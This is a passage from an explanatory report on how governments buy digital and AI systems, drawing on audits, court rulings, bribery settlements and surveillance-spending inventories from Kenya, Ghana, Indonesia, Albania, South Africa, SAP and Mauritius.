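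Nyakundi suspended the ruling for 120 days, until about late March 2027, because the fee helps fund a platform that processes about 26,000 claims a day. The fee will lapse unless the government consults the public by then and publishes an assessment explaining how it calculated the charge. Hospitals will get no refunds for past deductions, allAfrica reported.

The petitioners therefore won the legal argument but recovered no money. The ruling does force the government to justify a price it had never publicly explained. It also leaves the consortium's income uncertain, which could push the state to renegotiate or find the money elsewhere.

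### What happened after the audit

The Auditor-General's reports go to parliament, which is supposed to act on them. In the foreword to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2023/2024* (2025), Gathungu wrote that follow-up was ineffective, that most audit queries recurred in later years, and that some officials failed to account for public money "with impunity". Kenyan law allows the finance minister to sanction a body that does not resolve the auditors' concerns, but Gathungu reported that the government had failed to apply the necessary sanctions.

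None of the seven findings for the medical services department in the 2024/25 summary concerns the platform. This does not show that the ministry had fixed the contract, because a summary covers only the main points. One of the findings concerns a similar payment model. Under the National Equipment Service Programme, the ministry and the county governments signed seven-year contracts with seven suppliers of medical equipment, who receive a fixed fee for each service.

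For 120 services that the health insurer covers, the suppliers' fees range from 80 to 255 percent of the revenue each service brings in, and they exceed 100 percent for nine of the services. At 255 percent, a hospital that earns Sh100 from the insurer for a scan or test would owe its equipment supplier Sh255.

The evaluation of bidders also looked weak. The tender required average turnover of at least Sh1 billion over three years and five similar contracts in the previous five years. Three of the firms had been operating for less than two years when they bid, and another had existed for 74 days. A new company may be a joint venture that relies on its parents' experience, as the High Court accepted for the platform consortium, but the auditors doubted that these suppliers had the technical ability.

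The equipment contracts are relevant to AI because they show that per-use fees can hide a bad price. A charge of a few shillings for each claim screened may look small in a contract. Whether the buyer can afford it becomes clear only when someone multiplies the fee by the expected volume and compares the total with what the service earns or saves.

### Ghana: payments ahead of connections

In Ghana, the dispute is about how much of the contracted work was delivered. The health ministry agreed to pay Lightwave, a private software company, $100 million to connect 950 health facilities to an electronic records system. Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, who became health minister in 2025, said the company had connected about 450 facilities and received more than $77 million.

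On those figures, Lightwave had completed 47 percent of the connections and received at least 77 percent of the money. The state had paid about $171,000 for each connected facility, compared with the average price of about $105,000 implied by the contract. That left $23 million to connect the remaining 500 facilities, or $46,000 each.

These averages could mislead because suppliers usually spend more at the start, when they buy servers and write or adapt the software, and a large hospital costs more to connect than a rural clinic. If Lightwave had begun with the largest hospitals, somewhat higher early payments would be reasonable. To judge the payments, an auditor would need the agreed payment schedule, the equipment lists and a record of what the company installed at each site.

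The system suffered an outage in 2025, and the ministry and the company disputed access to its data. The ministry turned to a replacement, the Ghana Healthcare Information Management System. Lightwave and a former health minister have rejected the accusations against them. Akandoh's figures remain one side's account unless confirmed by a trial or a forensic audit, in which investigators trace payments and gather evidence fit for court.

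Akandoh also had a political reason to find fault, because he took office after a change of government in January 2025 and was describing a contract he had inherited from his opponents. His figures may still be right, and counts of connected facilities are easy to check. It is harder to establish who blocked access to data, because both sides may have been able to change the system's settings.

Even if the dispute ends in Lightwave's favor, the contract shows why a buyer should hold money back. Kenya's Treasury kept more of its bargaining power in a smaller purchase, a $3.0 million electronic procurement system it ordered in April 2022 under a contract that ran until April 2025. The system still had technical problems and a backlog of suppliers waiting to register, but the Treasury had paid only 45 percent of the price by October 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor-General, and could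 still withhold the rest.

### The two contracts compared

| | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Sh104.8 billion (about $810 million) | $100 million |
| Facilities to connect | No number in the contract | 950 |
| Delivery | National launch in October 2024, too early according to the High Court | About 450 facilities, by the minister's account |
| Payment | Fees on contributions, claims and product tracking over ten years | More than $77 million, by the minister's account |
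| Ownership and control | Consortium keeps the software; infrastructure passes to the state | Ministry and company dispute access to the data |
| Leaving | High Court declined to cancel, citing disruption | Ministry moved to a replacement after the 2025 outage |

Ghana's contract was easier to check because it specified the number of facilities, so the minister could compare figures and allege a shortfall. Kenya's auditors could only report that the number was missing. Kenya's payment model looks safer in principle because the consortium earns nothing from a clinic that submits no claims. But the fees reward volume, and the contract did not tie them to a list of clinics the consortium had to reach.

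A fraud detector could be connected to all 950 facilities and still flag the wrong claims, so the buyer of an AI system would need to tie part of each payment to results on its own records. These could include both the share of flagged claims that investigators later confirm as fraudulent and the share of known frauds that the system misses. Paying for confirmed flags alone would tempt the supplier to flag only the most obvious cases.

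Ghana moved to another system, but the dispute over data shows that a replacement is of limited use without the old records. Kenya would find switching harder because hospitals receive payments through the platform. If it failed during a changeover, clinics could run out of cash within weeks. An exit clause for such a system should therefore require the old supplier to keep processing claims while the new one starts, at a price fixed in the original contract.

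### What an audit can establish

Kenya's auditors established a good deal from documents alone. They could compare the purchase with the budget, read the ownership clauses, and check whether the contract specified how many clinics it covered. The same checks work for AI purchases with almost no change, and they require accountants and lawyers rather than engineers.

None of the six findings concerns whether the software worked, partly because the audit period ended three months before the national launch. This also fits the expectation that auditors without technical staff will catch irregular paperwork more often than poor performance. In the High Court, Mwamuye declined to second-guess the technical evaluation because courts lack the expertise. If neither auditors nor judges can assess a system, the ministry's own evaluation goes largely unchecked.

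Suppliers can also control the evidence that auditors need. Under Kenya's previous public insurer, the National Health Insurance Fund, only the vendor of the claims system had administrative rights, including access to the log files that record each transaction. Gathungu reported that her staff could not examine those files, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Four years on*. Without them, an auditor can confirm that the fund paid a claim but may be unable to tell who approved or altered it.

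The risk is greater with AI because an auditor checking why a system rejected a claim would need the data it received, the score it gave, the version of the model in use that day, and any change staff made to the result. If the supplier retrains the model and discards the old version, nobody can repeat the decision. The contract must therefore require the supplier to keep these records and give them directly to the auditors. Kenya's insurer also uses an algorithm to predict the incomes of people without formal jobs, so auditors would need the same records to check what families are charged.

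Time and money limit the auditors too. The constitution gives Gathungu's office six months after the financial year ends to report, but government bodies have three months to submit their accounts, which leaves about three months for the audit. The office must also cover 376 mid-level public hospitals and more than 9,000 secondary schools, and Gathungu has repeatedly asked for more funding. It would be unrealistic to expect the same staff to test a national claims engine in those three months each year.

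The timing makes the findings less useful. Gathungu signed the platform report nearly three months after the national launch, when the contract was in force and patients depended on the system. Reviewing the draft contract would have taken the auditors little extra work, since most of their objections came from reading the contract. Some auditors avoid reviewing contracts in advance because they would later have to judge a deal they had helped to shape. An independent technical panel could do the early review and leave the auditors free to examine the result.

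A clean audit opinion means that the accounts are free of significant errors, not that the government spent the money well. In 2024/25 Kenya's auditors gave clean opinions on ten statements of government revenue but reported problems with nine of them.

### Why known scandals cannot show how common the problem is

Kenya's contract is well known because an independent office read it and published its findings, and citizens then went to court. A country without such an office might have a worse contract that nobody outside the ministry has seen. Suppose two states each sign 100 technology contracts, 20 of them bad, and auditors examine 50 contracts in one state and 5 in the other. If the auditors recognize every bad contract they read, newspapers will report roughly ten scandals in the first state and one in the second. Readers would conclude that the better-audited state had ten times as many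 bad contracts.

The same bias occurs within a country. In August 2026 Kenya's procurement regulator named 20 state agencies, including Kenyatta National Hospital, that had failed to provide records, so it could not establish whether they had bought goods and services lawfully, according to Capital FM's *KNH among 20 State Agencies flagged for frustrating procurement audits* (2026). An agency that hands over its files may have findings published against it, while one that withholds them is criticized only for withholding them. Some of the 20 may keep poor records, so their failure to provide them does not prove corruption.

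Politics also affects which cases surface. Ghana's minister was examining a contract inherited from his opponents. If the previous government had won the election, the shortfall he alleged might not have become public. Large contracts also attract more journalists and petitioners than small ones, so a school district's $50,000 chatbot may never receive any scrutiny.

The Kenyan and Ghanaian cases therefore show how a purchase can go wrong and which contract terms make it hard to fix, but not how often AI purchases fail. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to select contracts at random, including those nobody has complained about, and examine them all in the same way. Random selection also lets researchers test whether audits change officials' behavior, and several governments have allowed economists to study this.

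## Criminal cases and judgments: Albania, South Africa, Indonesia and SAP

Kenya's auditors could show that the health ministry had avoided an open tender, but not whether anyone had profited as a result. Prosecutors can find out more because they can seize phones, trace bank transfers and compel witnesses to testify. Their files are therefore the most likely place to find proof of procurement capture.

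In Indonesia, prosecutors say the education ministry wrote a specification to fit one product. Albanian prosecutors suspect a group of rigging tenders at the state IT agency, which built the country's AI "minister". The German software company SAP admitted bribing officials through intermediaries. In South Africa, judges found a welfare-payments contract invalid for reasons other than corruption, but then had to let the supplier continue.

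The four cases differ in legal weight. SAP has accepted the facts in its case, and South Africa's highest court has issued a final judgment. The convicted Indonesian minister is appealing, and no court has tried the Albanian suspects. None of the cases concerns the purchase of an AI system, but South Africa's comes closest because the supplier had to verify welfare recipients using biometric data.

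### Indonesia: a specification for one product

Indonesia's education ministry bought Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, for schools across the country while Nadiem Makarim was minister. Prosecutors allege that the ministry had already tried Chromebooks, with poor results, before it wrote a specification that only Chromebooks could meet. Chromebooks do much of their work online, a drawback for schools with weak connections. Google invested in Gojek, the ride-hailing company Makarim had earlier co-founded. This investment suggests a possible motive but does not prove one.

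The case also covers Chrome Device Management, Google's licensed service for controlling the laptops remotely. A ministry that requires Google's operating system decides who can sell it that service, and the cost continues after the laptops arrive. The same would happen if a ministry specified an AI tutor that ran on only one company's cloud.

The Jakarta Corruption Court sentenced Makarim to ten years in prison and fined him Rp1 billion, with one dissenting opinion, according to CNN Indonesia's *Fakta-Fakta Vonis Kasus Laptop Nadiem Makarim* (2026). It also ordered him to pay Rp809.5 billion (roughly $50 million) in restitution. Both sides appealed. CNN Indonesia's *Kejagung Resmi Ajukan Banding Vonis 10 Tahun Penjara Nadiem Makarim* (2026) reported that prosecutors had asked for 18 years and objected that the sentence was less than two-thirds of that.

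Makarim's lawyers said the judges had disregarded evidence, and planned to complain to the Judicial Commission, which oversees judges' conduct (Lai, 2026, *Nadiem, prosecutors appeal Chromebook graft verdict*). In August, Makarim himself claimed that intimidation and pressure lay behind the verdict, and said he believed the judges had first decided to acquit him (Simanjuntak, 2026, *Nadiem Singgung Ada Tekanan di Balik Vonis Kasus Chromebook*).

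On 24 September 2026 the Jakarta High Court upheld Nadiem Makarim's conviction but cut his sentence to nine years (CNN Indonesia, *Hukuman Nadiem Makarim Dipotong Jadi 9 Tahun Penjara*, 2026). It also reduced the restitution to Rp548.7 billion (Metro TV, *Pengadilan Tinggi Jakarta Turunkan Vonis Uang Pengganti Nadiem jadi Rp548,7 M*, 2026). Makarim is seeking a further appeal (Hanung, *Court cuts Nadiem's sentence but he seeks another appeal*, 2026).

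Indonesian law limits restitution to what the defendant gained from the crime. The two courts agreed that Makarim was guilty but disagreed about how much he had received, so the amounts they could make him repay for the same purchase differed by about a third, or Rp261 billion.

The specification is also harder to judge than a bribe, because a minister can have good reasons to overrule a disappointing trial. The product may have improved since, or it may be cheaper to maintain than its rivals. Distinguishing a good reason from an excuse requires dated drafts of the specification, the trial report and a record of who asked for the change. Courts can obtain these documents, but a conviction does not mean the judges accepted every allegation.

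A ministry buying AI could make this easier by publishing the results of each pilot before it writes the specification. It could then require any official who goes against the results to explain why in writing. The rule would not take engineers to enforce, and it would also protect an honest official who had sound reasons.

### Albania: the agency behind the AI minister

Albania's state IT agency, AKSHI, built Diella, a chatbot that first helped citizens obtain documents through the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella minister for public procurement. He promised it would gradually take over tender decisions and free them of corruption. Three months later, a court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest over suspected tender rigging.

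SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organized crime, accuses Karçanaj and others, including the businessman Ergys Agasi, of belonging to a structured criminal group. According to Gazeta Jon's *Dosja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026), the suspects as a group are also accused of breaching equality in tenders, unlawful competition through violence, unlawful deprivation of liberty and money laundering. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports a narrower accusation against Karçanaj, that she breached the equality of bidders as part of the group.

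Together, the charges suggest that the group used threats and detention against rivals while officials treated bidders unequally. In economic models of favoritism, an official usually tilts the scores or sells a bidder the chance to change its offer. If the Albanian allegations are true, a tender file could look clean because the pressure happened outside it, and an auditor might see only that a competitor had withdrawn or never bid.

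Karçanaj's lawyers have won one appeal, in which the Supreme Court replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report on the first and third Tuesday of each month. The judges were deciding how far to restrict her during the investigation, not whether she was guilty.

Karçanaj spent about three hours and twenty minutes at the prosecutors' office with her lawyer on Monday 12 October 2026, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* The visit fell outside her reporting schedule, so prosecutors may have been questioning her. Police had arrested Agasi in late August, and investigators were also examining his links to a former head of the state intelligence service, who is under house arrest. The case was still at the investigation stage.

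When the arrests were made, there was no public sign that Diella had scored or awarded any tenders. Its known work involved citizens' documents, and its role in procurement was still only planned. None of the reported charges concerns the chatbot, so the case provides no evidence about whether it would judge bids fairly.

The case raises the question of who would control Diella. Managers at the agency that runs an AI evaluator could change its instructions, the scoring criteria or the documents it receives. If the prosecutors are right about AKSHI, bidders would have good reason to distrust an evaluator run by that agency. Another body would need to hold the records of every version and every score.

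Automating the award might reduce favoritism within the committee, but it would not address the violence that prosecutors allege in Albania. Even a perfectly fair evaluator can score only the bids it receives, so it cannot help a company whose owner has withdrawn after a threat.

### SAP: bribes through intermediaries

SAP sells software that many governments use to run their accounts, payroll and purchasing. In January 2024 it settled with US authorities, which can prosecute foreign companies for bribery abroad if their shares trade in the United States. Under the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), prosecutors filed charges but agreed to suspend them for three years if SAP met certain conditions. SAP admitted the facts and agreed not to contradict them in public.

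The criminal case against SAP covers bribery in South Africa and Indonesia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP to Pay Over $220M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Investigations*. Between about 2013 and 2017, SAP bribed South African officials to gain advantages in contracts with the cities of Johannesburg and Tshwane, the water department and the state electricity company, Eskom. It did the same in Indonesia between about 2015 and 2018 for contracts with the fisheries ministry and the telecommunications access agency. The bribes included cash, bank transfers, political contributions and luxury goods bought on shopping trips.

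The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, brought a parallel civil case that also covered Malawi, Kenya, Tanzania, Ghana and Azerbaijan. SEC (2024) found that SAP had used intermediaries and consultants to pay officials and had recorded the bribes as ordinary business expenses. Some intermediaries could not show that they had done the contracted work. SAP recorded the payments as commissions, according to *German Software Giant SAP Settles FCPA Investigation* (Stellmach, Meyer and colleagues, 2024). In Azerbaijan, however, an SAP employee gave gifts directly, according to NYU's case summary *SAP SE*.

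The intermediaries were companies that worked on SAP's behalf to win public-sector customers, and five of them were South African. One SAP employee in Indonesia also worked at times for the intermediary there.

This arrangement hides the bribe from the government's auditors. They can examine the state's contract with SAP, where the price may look normal and the invoices may match the software. The bribe is in a second contract, between SAP and the intermediary, which the auditors have no right to see. Reading contracts worked well for Kenya's auditors, but it would not have revealed anything wrong here.

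Foreign AI companies may also rely on local resellers and consultants to reach ministries. A tender could require each bidder to name everyone it pays to help win the contract, state each fee and accept cancellation if the declaration is false. If a bidder lied, the state could then end the contract without having to prove bribery. SAP stopped paying sales commissions to third parties worldwide and banned all sales commissions on public contracts in high-risk markets.

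SAP did not report itself, and it began cooperating only after South African investigative journalists published the allegations in 2017. It had already settled a bribery case over Panama with the SEC in 2016, and the Indonesian scheme continued for about two years afterward.

Prosecutors calculated SAP's $118.8 million criminal penalty from a base fine of $150 million, which reflected the size of the scheme, the seniority of the officials and other factors. They applied a multiplier of 1.2 to 2.4, based on how blameworthy the company was, to get a range of $180 million to $360 million. They started a tenth of the way up that range, at $198 million, and took off 40 percent because SAP had cooperated and reformed.

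| Payment | Amount | What SAP can set against it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty, Justice Department | $118.8 million | Up to $55.1 million that it pays in South Africa |
| Forfeiture of profits, Justice Department | $103.4 million | $85 million that it pays to the SEC |
| Repayment of profits and interest, SEC | Over $98 million | Up to $59 million that it pays in South Africa |

The total is about $236 million, including interest. Adding the three amounts gives about $320 million because that counts most of the profits twice.

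Of the seven countries, only South Africa has claims that reduce what SAP owes in the United States. It had its own investigation and could share in the money, while the US terms set nothing aside for Malawi or Tanzania. A state with few prosecutors can therefore be a victim in a successful bribery case and recover nothing, although it could still bring its own case.

SAP made $103.4 million from the schemes and had to pay $222 million, excluding interest. On those figures, a company that cared only about money would expect to gain from the same schemes if it thought the chance of detection was below about 47 percent. Without the discount for cooperation, that threshold would be about 34 percent. This is a rough test of deterrence because it ignores legal fees, lost customers, the risk of prison for employees, and the bans that development banks such as the World Bank can impose on bidding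 for projects they finance.

### South Africa: the invalid contract that had to continue

The South African Social Security Agency is responsible for paying grants to children, older people and people with disabilities. In February 2012 it hired a private company, Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), to pay these grants nationwide for five years. CPS enrolled nearly 21 million people and collected their biometric data to confirm who was receiving the money.

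AllPay, a losing bidder, went to court and won in 2013. The judges found that the agency had not confirmed CPS's claims about Black economic empowerment, a set of ownership and management standards that count in South African tenders. The agency had also not clearly explained, in a notice to bidders, what it required for biometric verification. Only CPS reached the second stage, so the agency had no other price for comparison.

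In Indonesia, prosecutors allege that a specification was so narrow that it determined the winner. South Africa's specification also left a single bidder, but because it was too vague. The agency was at fault and CPS did nothing wrong, so the case does not prove procurement capture. An agency buying face recognition could easily make the same mistake by asking for "verification" without specifying how often, for which payments and with what error rate.

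In *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v Chief Executive Officer* (2014), the Constitutional Court of South Africa declared the social grant payment contract with Cash Paymaster Services (CPS) invalid. Courts normally reverse the effects of an unlawful contract, but stopping this one would have stopped the grants, so the Court suspended its declaration and CPS remained bound by the contract. The South African Social Security Agency had to start a new tender within 30 days, with new evaluators, and report to the Court every quarter.

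The judges also set the length of the new contract at five years, a decision they would ordinarily have left to the government. CPS said it had already spent R1.3 billion on equipment and other capital costs. A new supplier with similar costs could spread them over five years at R260 million a year. But the agency wanted to take over payments itself in 2017, so it expected a new supplier to have little more than a year to recover the whole sum. It thought that probably nobody except CPS would bid for such a short contract, in which case a new tender would have handed the work back to CPS.

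The switching-cost model describes this problem, in which a supplier's past investment protects it from rivals. The Court responded by making the contract long enough to attract other bidders. A lender or regulator that requires a state to retender an AI system may need to do the same. A one-year contract favors the incumbent if a newcomer must first convert records and retrain a model.

There was no reliable estimate of how long a change of supplier would take, and each party gave one that suited it. AllPay, which wanted the work, estimated nine and a half months at most. CPS thought a new tender alone would take at least 12 months, and the agency thought it would take at least 24 months to have a new system running. The parties also disputed the price of CPS's service. An expert for AllPay calculated that the agency would have saved R926 million over five years with AllPay, while the agency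 said the CPS contract was saving it R800 million a year compared with the old fees.

The Court could not settle these disputes, but it rejected CPS's argument that it could walk away from an invalid contract. The judges held that a company performing a public function takes on constitutional duties, and that CPS had to keep a workable system running until another was ready. They also held that CPS should not suffer a loss from the invalid contract but had no right to profit from it.

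The agency ran a new tender but decided in October 2015 not to award the contract. It told the Court it would pay the grants itself after CPS's five-year contract ended on 31 March 2017. The judges then stopped supervising it. By April 2016 the responsible officials knew they would miss the deadline. CPS warned them in May, and lawyers advised them several times to tell the Court. The minister, Bathabile Dlamini, said she learned of the problem only in October.

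The agency applied to the Court on 28 February 2017, a month before the contract expired, and tried to withdraw its application the next day. It had no agreement with CPS and no other plan. The Black Sash Trust, a human rights organization, brought its own urgent case, and the Court ruled on 17 March, two weeks before the grants were due to stop.

The Constitutional Court of South Africa accepted in *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017) that CPS was the only body then able to pay the grants. The state-owned Post Office said it could soon do the work, but the Court had no way to test that claim in time. It ordered CPS and the agency to keep paying the grants for 12 months on the same terms. CPS could ask the Treasury to review the price and had to open its accounts to auditors. The Auditor-General and independent experts would report on the agency's plans every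 three months.

That order also kept CPS from charging the higher renewal price that the switching-cost model predicts. CPS wanted to negotiate new terms, but the Court refused to let it do so freely. Justice Johan Froneman acknowledged that the order tested the limits of the Court's power. Few countries' courts could order a private company to work for a year at a set price, so most states would have to rely on an exit clause with a fixed price.

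In 2018 the agency asked to extend CPS's contract by six months, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2018). It received a final extension, and the Post Office took over much of the work that year. CPS kept the contract for more than four years after the Court found the award invalid.

The technology was only part of the reason the agency did not leave on time. The Post Office's takeover shows that switching was possible with enough preparation. The agency had three years after the 2014 order and spent much of the last one concealing that it was not ready. A buyer with capable managers might have left on time. Lock-in therefore depends on the state's capacity as well as on the software.

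Holding people to account proved difficult. In September 2018 the Court made Dlamini, who had left the ministry, pay 20 percent of the applicants' legal costs herself (Politicsweb, *ConCourt ruling on Dlamini, SASSA debacle a victory*, 2018). Recovering CPS's profits took much longer. A judgment in April 2026 ordered CPS to refund R81.3 million (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Post Judgment Media Summary*, 2026). By then the company was in liquidation with about R50 million in undisputed assets, which other creditors were also claiming, so the agency may receive little or nothing.

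Even if the law bars a supplier from profiting from an unlawful contract, the buyer will recover little if the supplier has no money left by the time a court applies the rule. Besides holding back part of each payment, a buyer could ask for a bank guarantee at the start, though bidders would add its cost to their prices.

### What prosecutors and judges can prove

Case files are most useful for establishing intent. SAP's false commissions are a good example, because a company that does not know it is paying a bribe has no reason to invent a service to explain the payment. Prosecutors could connect the payments with particular officials and contracts, which an auditor could not have done from a ministry's files.

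A settlement is weaker evidence against people who did not sign it. The SAP agreement refers to the officials by labels such as "CoJ Official 1", and they took no part in negotiating it. SAP also had a reason to accept a version of events it might have contested at trial, because cooperating cut its penalty by 40 percent.

Profits can be harder to establish than SAP's exact figure suggests. In South Africa, auditors certified CPS's profit at about R252 million, but a later review questioned that amount, and the Treasury could not calculate a final figure without more information. The Court also declined to decide whether Lesaka Technologies, CPS's parent group, had made further profits through dealings between its companies, because that would have required a long inquiry and CPS had too little money to make one worthwhile.

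The four cases are not evidence of how often governments buy technology corruptly. US prosecutors had jurisdiction over SAP because its shares traded in New York. A privately owned AI vendor with no American business could pay the same bribes and never face US prosecution.

Legal outcomes can take more than a decade. SAP's schemes began in about 2013, and the company settled in 2024. The South African agency signed with CPS in 2012, and the Court ruled on the profits in 2026. If AI cases take as long, a corrupt contract from 2025 might not reach a final judgment until the late 2030s. The lack of AI bribery convictions today therefore does not show that these purchases are free of corruption.

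Courts are also poorly placed to judge whether a system works. South Africa's agency said that CPS had re-enrolled 99.76 percent of beneficiaries and was paying them efficiently, while AllPay called the service substandard. The Constitutional Court said its rules did not let it resolve disputed evidence, and it wrote an order that did not depend on who was right. SAP's penalty depended on the company's profits and conduct, so prosecutors did not need to assess the software. Whether a government bought a system corruptly or fairly does not show how well the system works.

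## Inventories of deals: surveillance systems and national chatbot agreements

Researchers who compile inventories try to list every deal in a market, including those that nobody has challenged, whereas prosecutors usually open a case because of a complaint or a leaked document. The most comprehensive inventory of AI surveillance in Africa covers "safe city" or "smart city" systems. These are networks of street cameras that send pictures to a police control room, where software recognizes faces and reads number plates. The findings apply fairly directly to other AI that governments buy as a large package on credit, but less well to small software subscriptions.

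### What the 2026 inventory counted

The Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics, published *Smart City Surveillance in Africa* in March 2026. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The researchers found that these 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million). Chinese companies supplied the vast majority of the systems.

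The researchers relied on public accounts, and they list several reasons why the true total is higher. Governments often keep surveillance spending secret, the researchers found no figures for two of the eleven countries, and the accounts of the other nine were incomplete. Nairametrics' *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending* (2026) gives a more exact total, which puts the top three buyers' share at about 55 percent.

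The national totals are not directly comparable. *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* (Onyeagoro, 2026) reports that Nigeria's figure matches the price of a single project, the National Public Security Communication System, which was also meant to give the police video conferencing. Mauritius's figure is the price of two 20-year leases, most of which the government has yet to pay. The countries also differ greatly in population. Mauritius committed about $360 per resident, and Nigeria about $2.

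The totals also depend on what researchers count. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance* (2023) puts Nigeria's known contracts at $2.7 billion over a decade, nearly six times the 2026 figure, because it included phone spyware, internet interception and social media monitoring. It is less clear why the 2026 study ranks Kenya third with $219 million, since the 2023 study found that Zambia had spent over $250 million on Chinese safe city systems, which should put it ahead of Kenya. Worldwide counts vary similarly. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* (Hicks, 2022) found that between 47 and 65 countries had bought the AI surveillance components of Chinese smart cities, while more than 100 had bought Chinese smart city technology of some kind. These inventories are good evidence that the market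 is large and that a few Chinese firms dominate it, but poor evidence of which buyers overpaid.

### How a tied loan settles the supplier

A tied loan is one that the borrower must spend on suppliers from the lender's country. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) quotes the 2026 inventory's finding that lenders made their "huge loans" conditional on buying Chinese technology and services. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical case, in which China Eximbank, a state-owned lender, might offer $250 million for Hikvision cameras and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services.

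In a tied package, the government commits to a supplier before there is a specification or a tender. A company offers the ministry a complete system with financing attached, and the government accepts a loan that it can spend only on that system. By the time the procurement office sees the purchase, a tender would be pointless because the loan would not cover any other bidder's system. The office makes a direct award and can truthfully record that only one supplier met the terms.

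If a loan required only that suppliers be Chinese, Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision could still bid against one another. A government with capable staff could hold that smaller competition before applying for the loan. Competition disappears completely only when the loan terms name the firms. Multilateral lenders generally ask for open competition, but a government that finds their rules slow can borrow elsewhere.

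Cheap credit may still be worth a higher price. Economists measure it by the grant element, *g*, the share of a loan that amounts to a gift because the interest is low and repayment is slow. If the loan covers the whole purchase, the buyer gains from a tied loan as long as

tied price < competitive price ÷ (1 − g).

AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project* puts the grant element of a safe city loan in Mauritius at 56 percent. At that level, the supplier the loan is tied to could charge almost 2.3 times the competitive price before the buyer lost money. But 56 percent implies a discount rate of about 10 percent a year on future repayments. At 5 percent, the grant element falls below 30 percent, and the supplier could charge only about 1.4 times the competitive price. To judge an offer, the ministry also has to know the competitive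 price, which is difficult if nobody else has bid.

Kenya's railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, partly financed by Chinese loans, gives some idea of how much non-competitive procurement can add to costs. According to allAfrica, the World Bank puts the railway's construction cost at $7.6 million per kilometre, a third more than the $5.7 million for Tanzania's electrified line, and partly blames the lack of competition. Irregular land purchases also raised the cost, and the two lines cross different terrain, so procurement cannot account for the whole gap.

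Surveillance systems have no unit like the kilometre for comparing prices. The 2026 totals work out to about $47,000 per camera in Nigeria and $114,000 in Mauritius, but the Mauritian price includes 20 years of service.

Lenders don't necessarily push these packages on unwilling buyers. The lender may choose the supplier, but the government decides whether to accept the loan. Hicks found no reports of Chinese state pressure to buy surveillance technology, and some officials said they had felt none. Malawi turned down the package that Chinese companies offered, according to the 2023 inventory.

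### Mauritius: the contracts behind one figure

Mauritius is a useful case because its auditors published the payment schedule. Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid in 2015. In December 2017 the police signed two 20-year leases with Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, for cameras, control centres and radios, and Huawei's contract to build the system dates from the same month. In April 2018 Mauritius Telecom borrowed $73.7 million from China Eximbank at 2 percent interest to cover part of Huawei's price, and the government guaranteed the loan. The loan came more than two years after Huawei's bid, so it supported a choice that officials had already made.

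| What the police pay for | Payments, before tax | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and control centre: advance | $13m once | $13m |
| Cameras and control centre: years 1 to 7 | $16.6m a year | $116.2m |
| Cameras and control centre: years 8 to 20 | $21.6m a year | $280.8m |
| Steel poles for cameras | $714,000 a year for 12 years, then $95,000 | $9.3m |
| Radio system | $2.3m a year | $46m |
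| Total | | $465.3m |

The inventory's $456 million is this total without the poles, which the police added in 2018. Even if the first annual fees had been due on signing, the police would have paid less than $200 million by March 2026, so more than $250 million of what the inventory counts as spending had not yet been paid.

The camera fee rises by 30 percent after the seventh year. The loan is a simpler explanation for this than the switching-cost model, in which a locked-in customer also pays more later. Mauritius Telecom had seven years before it had to start repaying the $73.7 million. Repaying it over the next 13 years takes about $5.7 million a year, close to the $5 million rise in the fee.

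The size of the leases is harder to explain. Repaying the whole loan with interest would cost about $94 million, a fifth of what the police agreed to pay. The rest has to cover the part of Huawei's price that the loan did not, maintenance, and whatever profit Mauritius Telecom makes. According to Lex's legal commentary *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers*, in the weekly *Mauritius Times*, the auditors wrote that the police had awarded the contract directly and had shown no evidence that anyone had checked whether the lease payments were fair.

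The auditors could not check the price themselves because the police withheld the leases, citing non-disclosure clauses. The auditors eventually saw only extracts. Mauritius's constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all records relating to public accounts, and the auditors said it was questionable whether the clauses were constitutional. The prime minister replied that they should have asked the Attorney-General for advice. Lex objected that the law provides for such advice on the meaning of legislation, not on a clause in a contract. The clause Lex quotes allowed disclosure with the other party's written permission, so a letter from Mauritius Telecom might have let the police release the leases.

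Kenya's auditors found most of the problems in the country's health platform by reading the contract. A government can prevent that kind of audit by agreeing to a one-paragraph confidentiality clause, and foreign AI suppliers have ordinary commercial reasons to ask for one. In Mauritius, the police also withheld payment records, so auditors could not verify about Rs 760 million (roughly $20 million) of payments up to June 2020.

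The auditors could still examine delivery. The system was due in June 2019. By late January 2021, the police had run acceptance tests at only 756 of the 2,000 sites that were sending footage, and only one of seven local control centres was in service, according to *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (L'Express, 2021). Police staff supervised the work without an outside consultant. One cause of delay was that some cameras had serial numbers that did not match the specification. Somebody was therefore checking the equipment, which many weak buyers would not have done.

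It was also unclear who held the footage. The government said the police kept it, but police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom did. The company then said a government data centre stored it. Whoever holds the recordings would have a strong bargaining position if the state wanted to change supplier.

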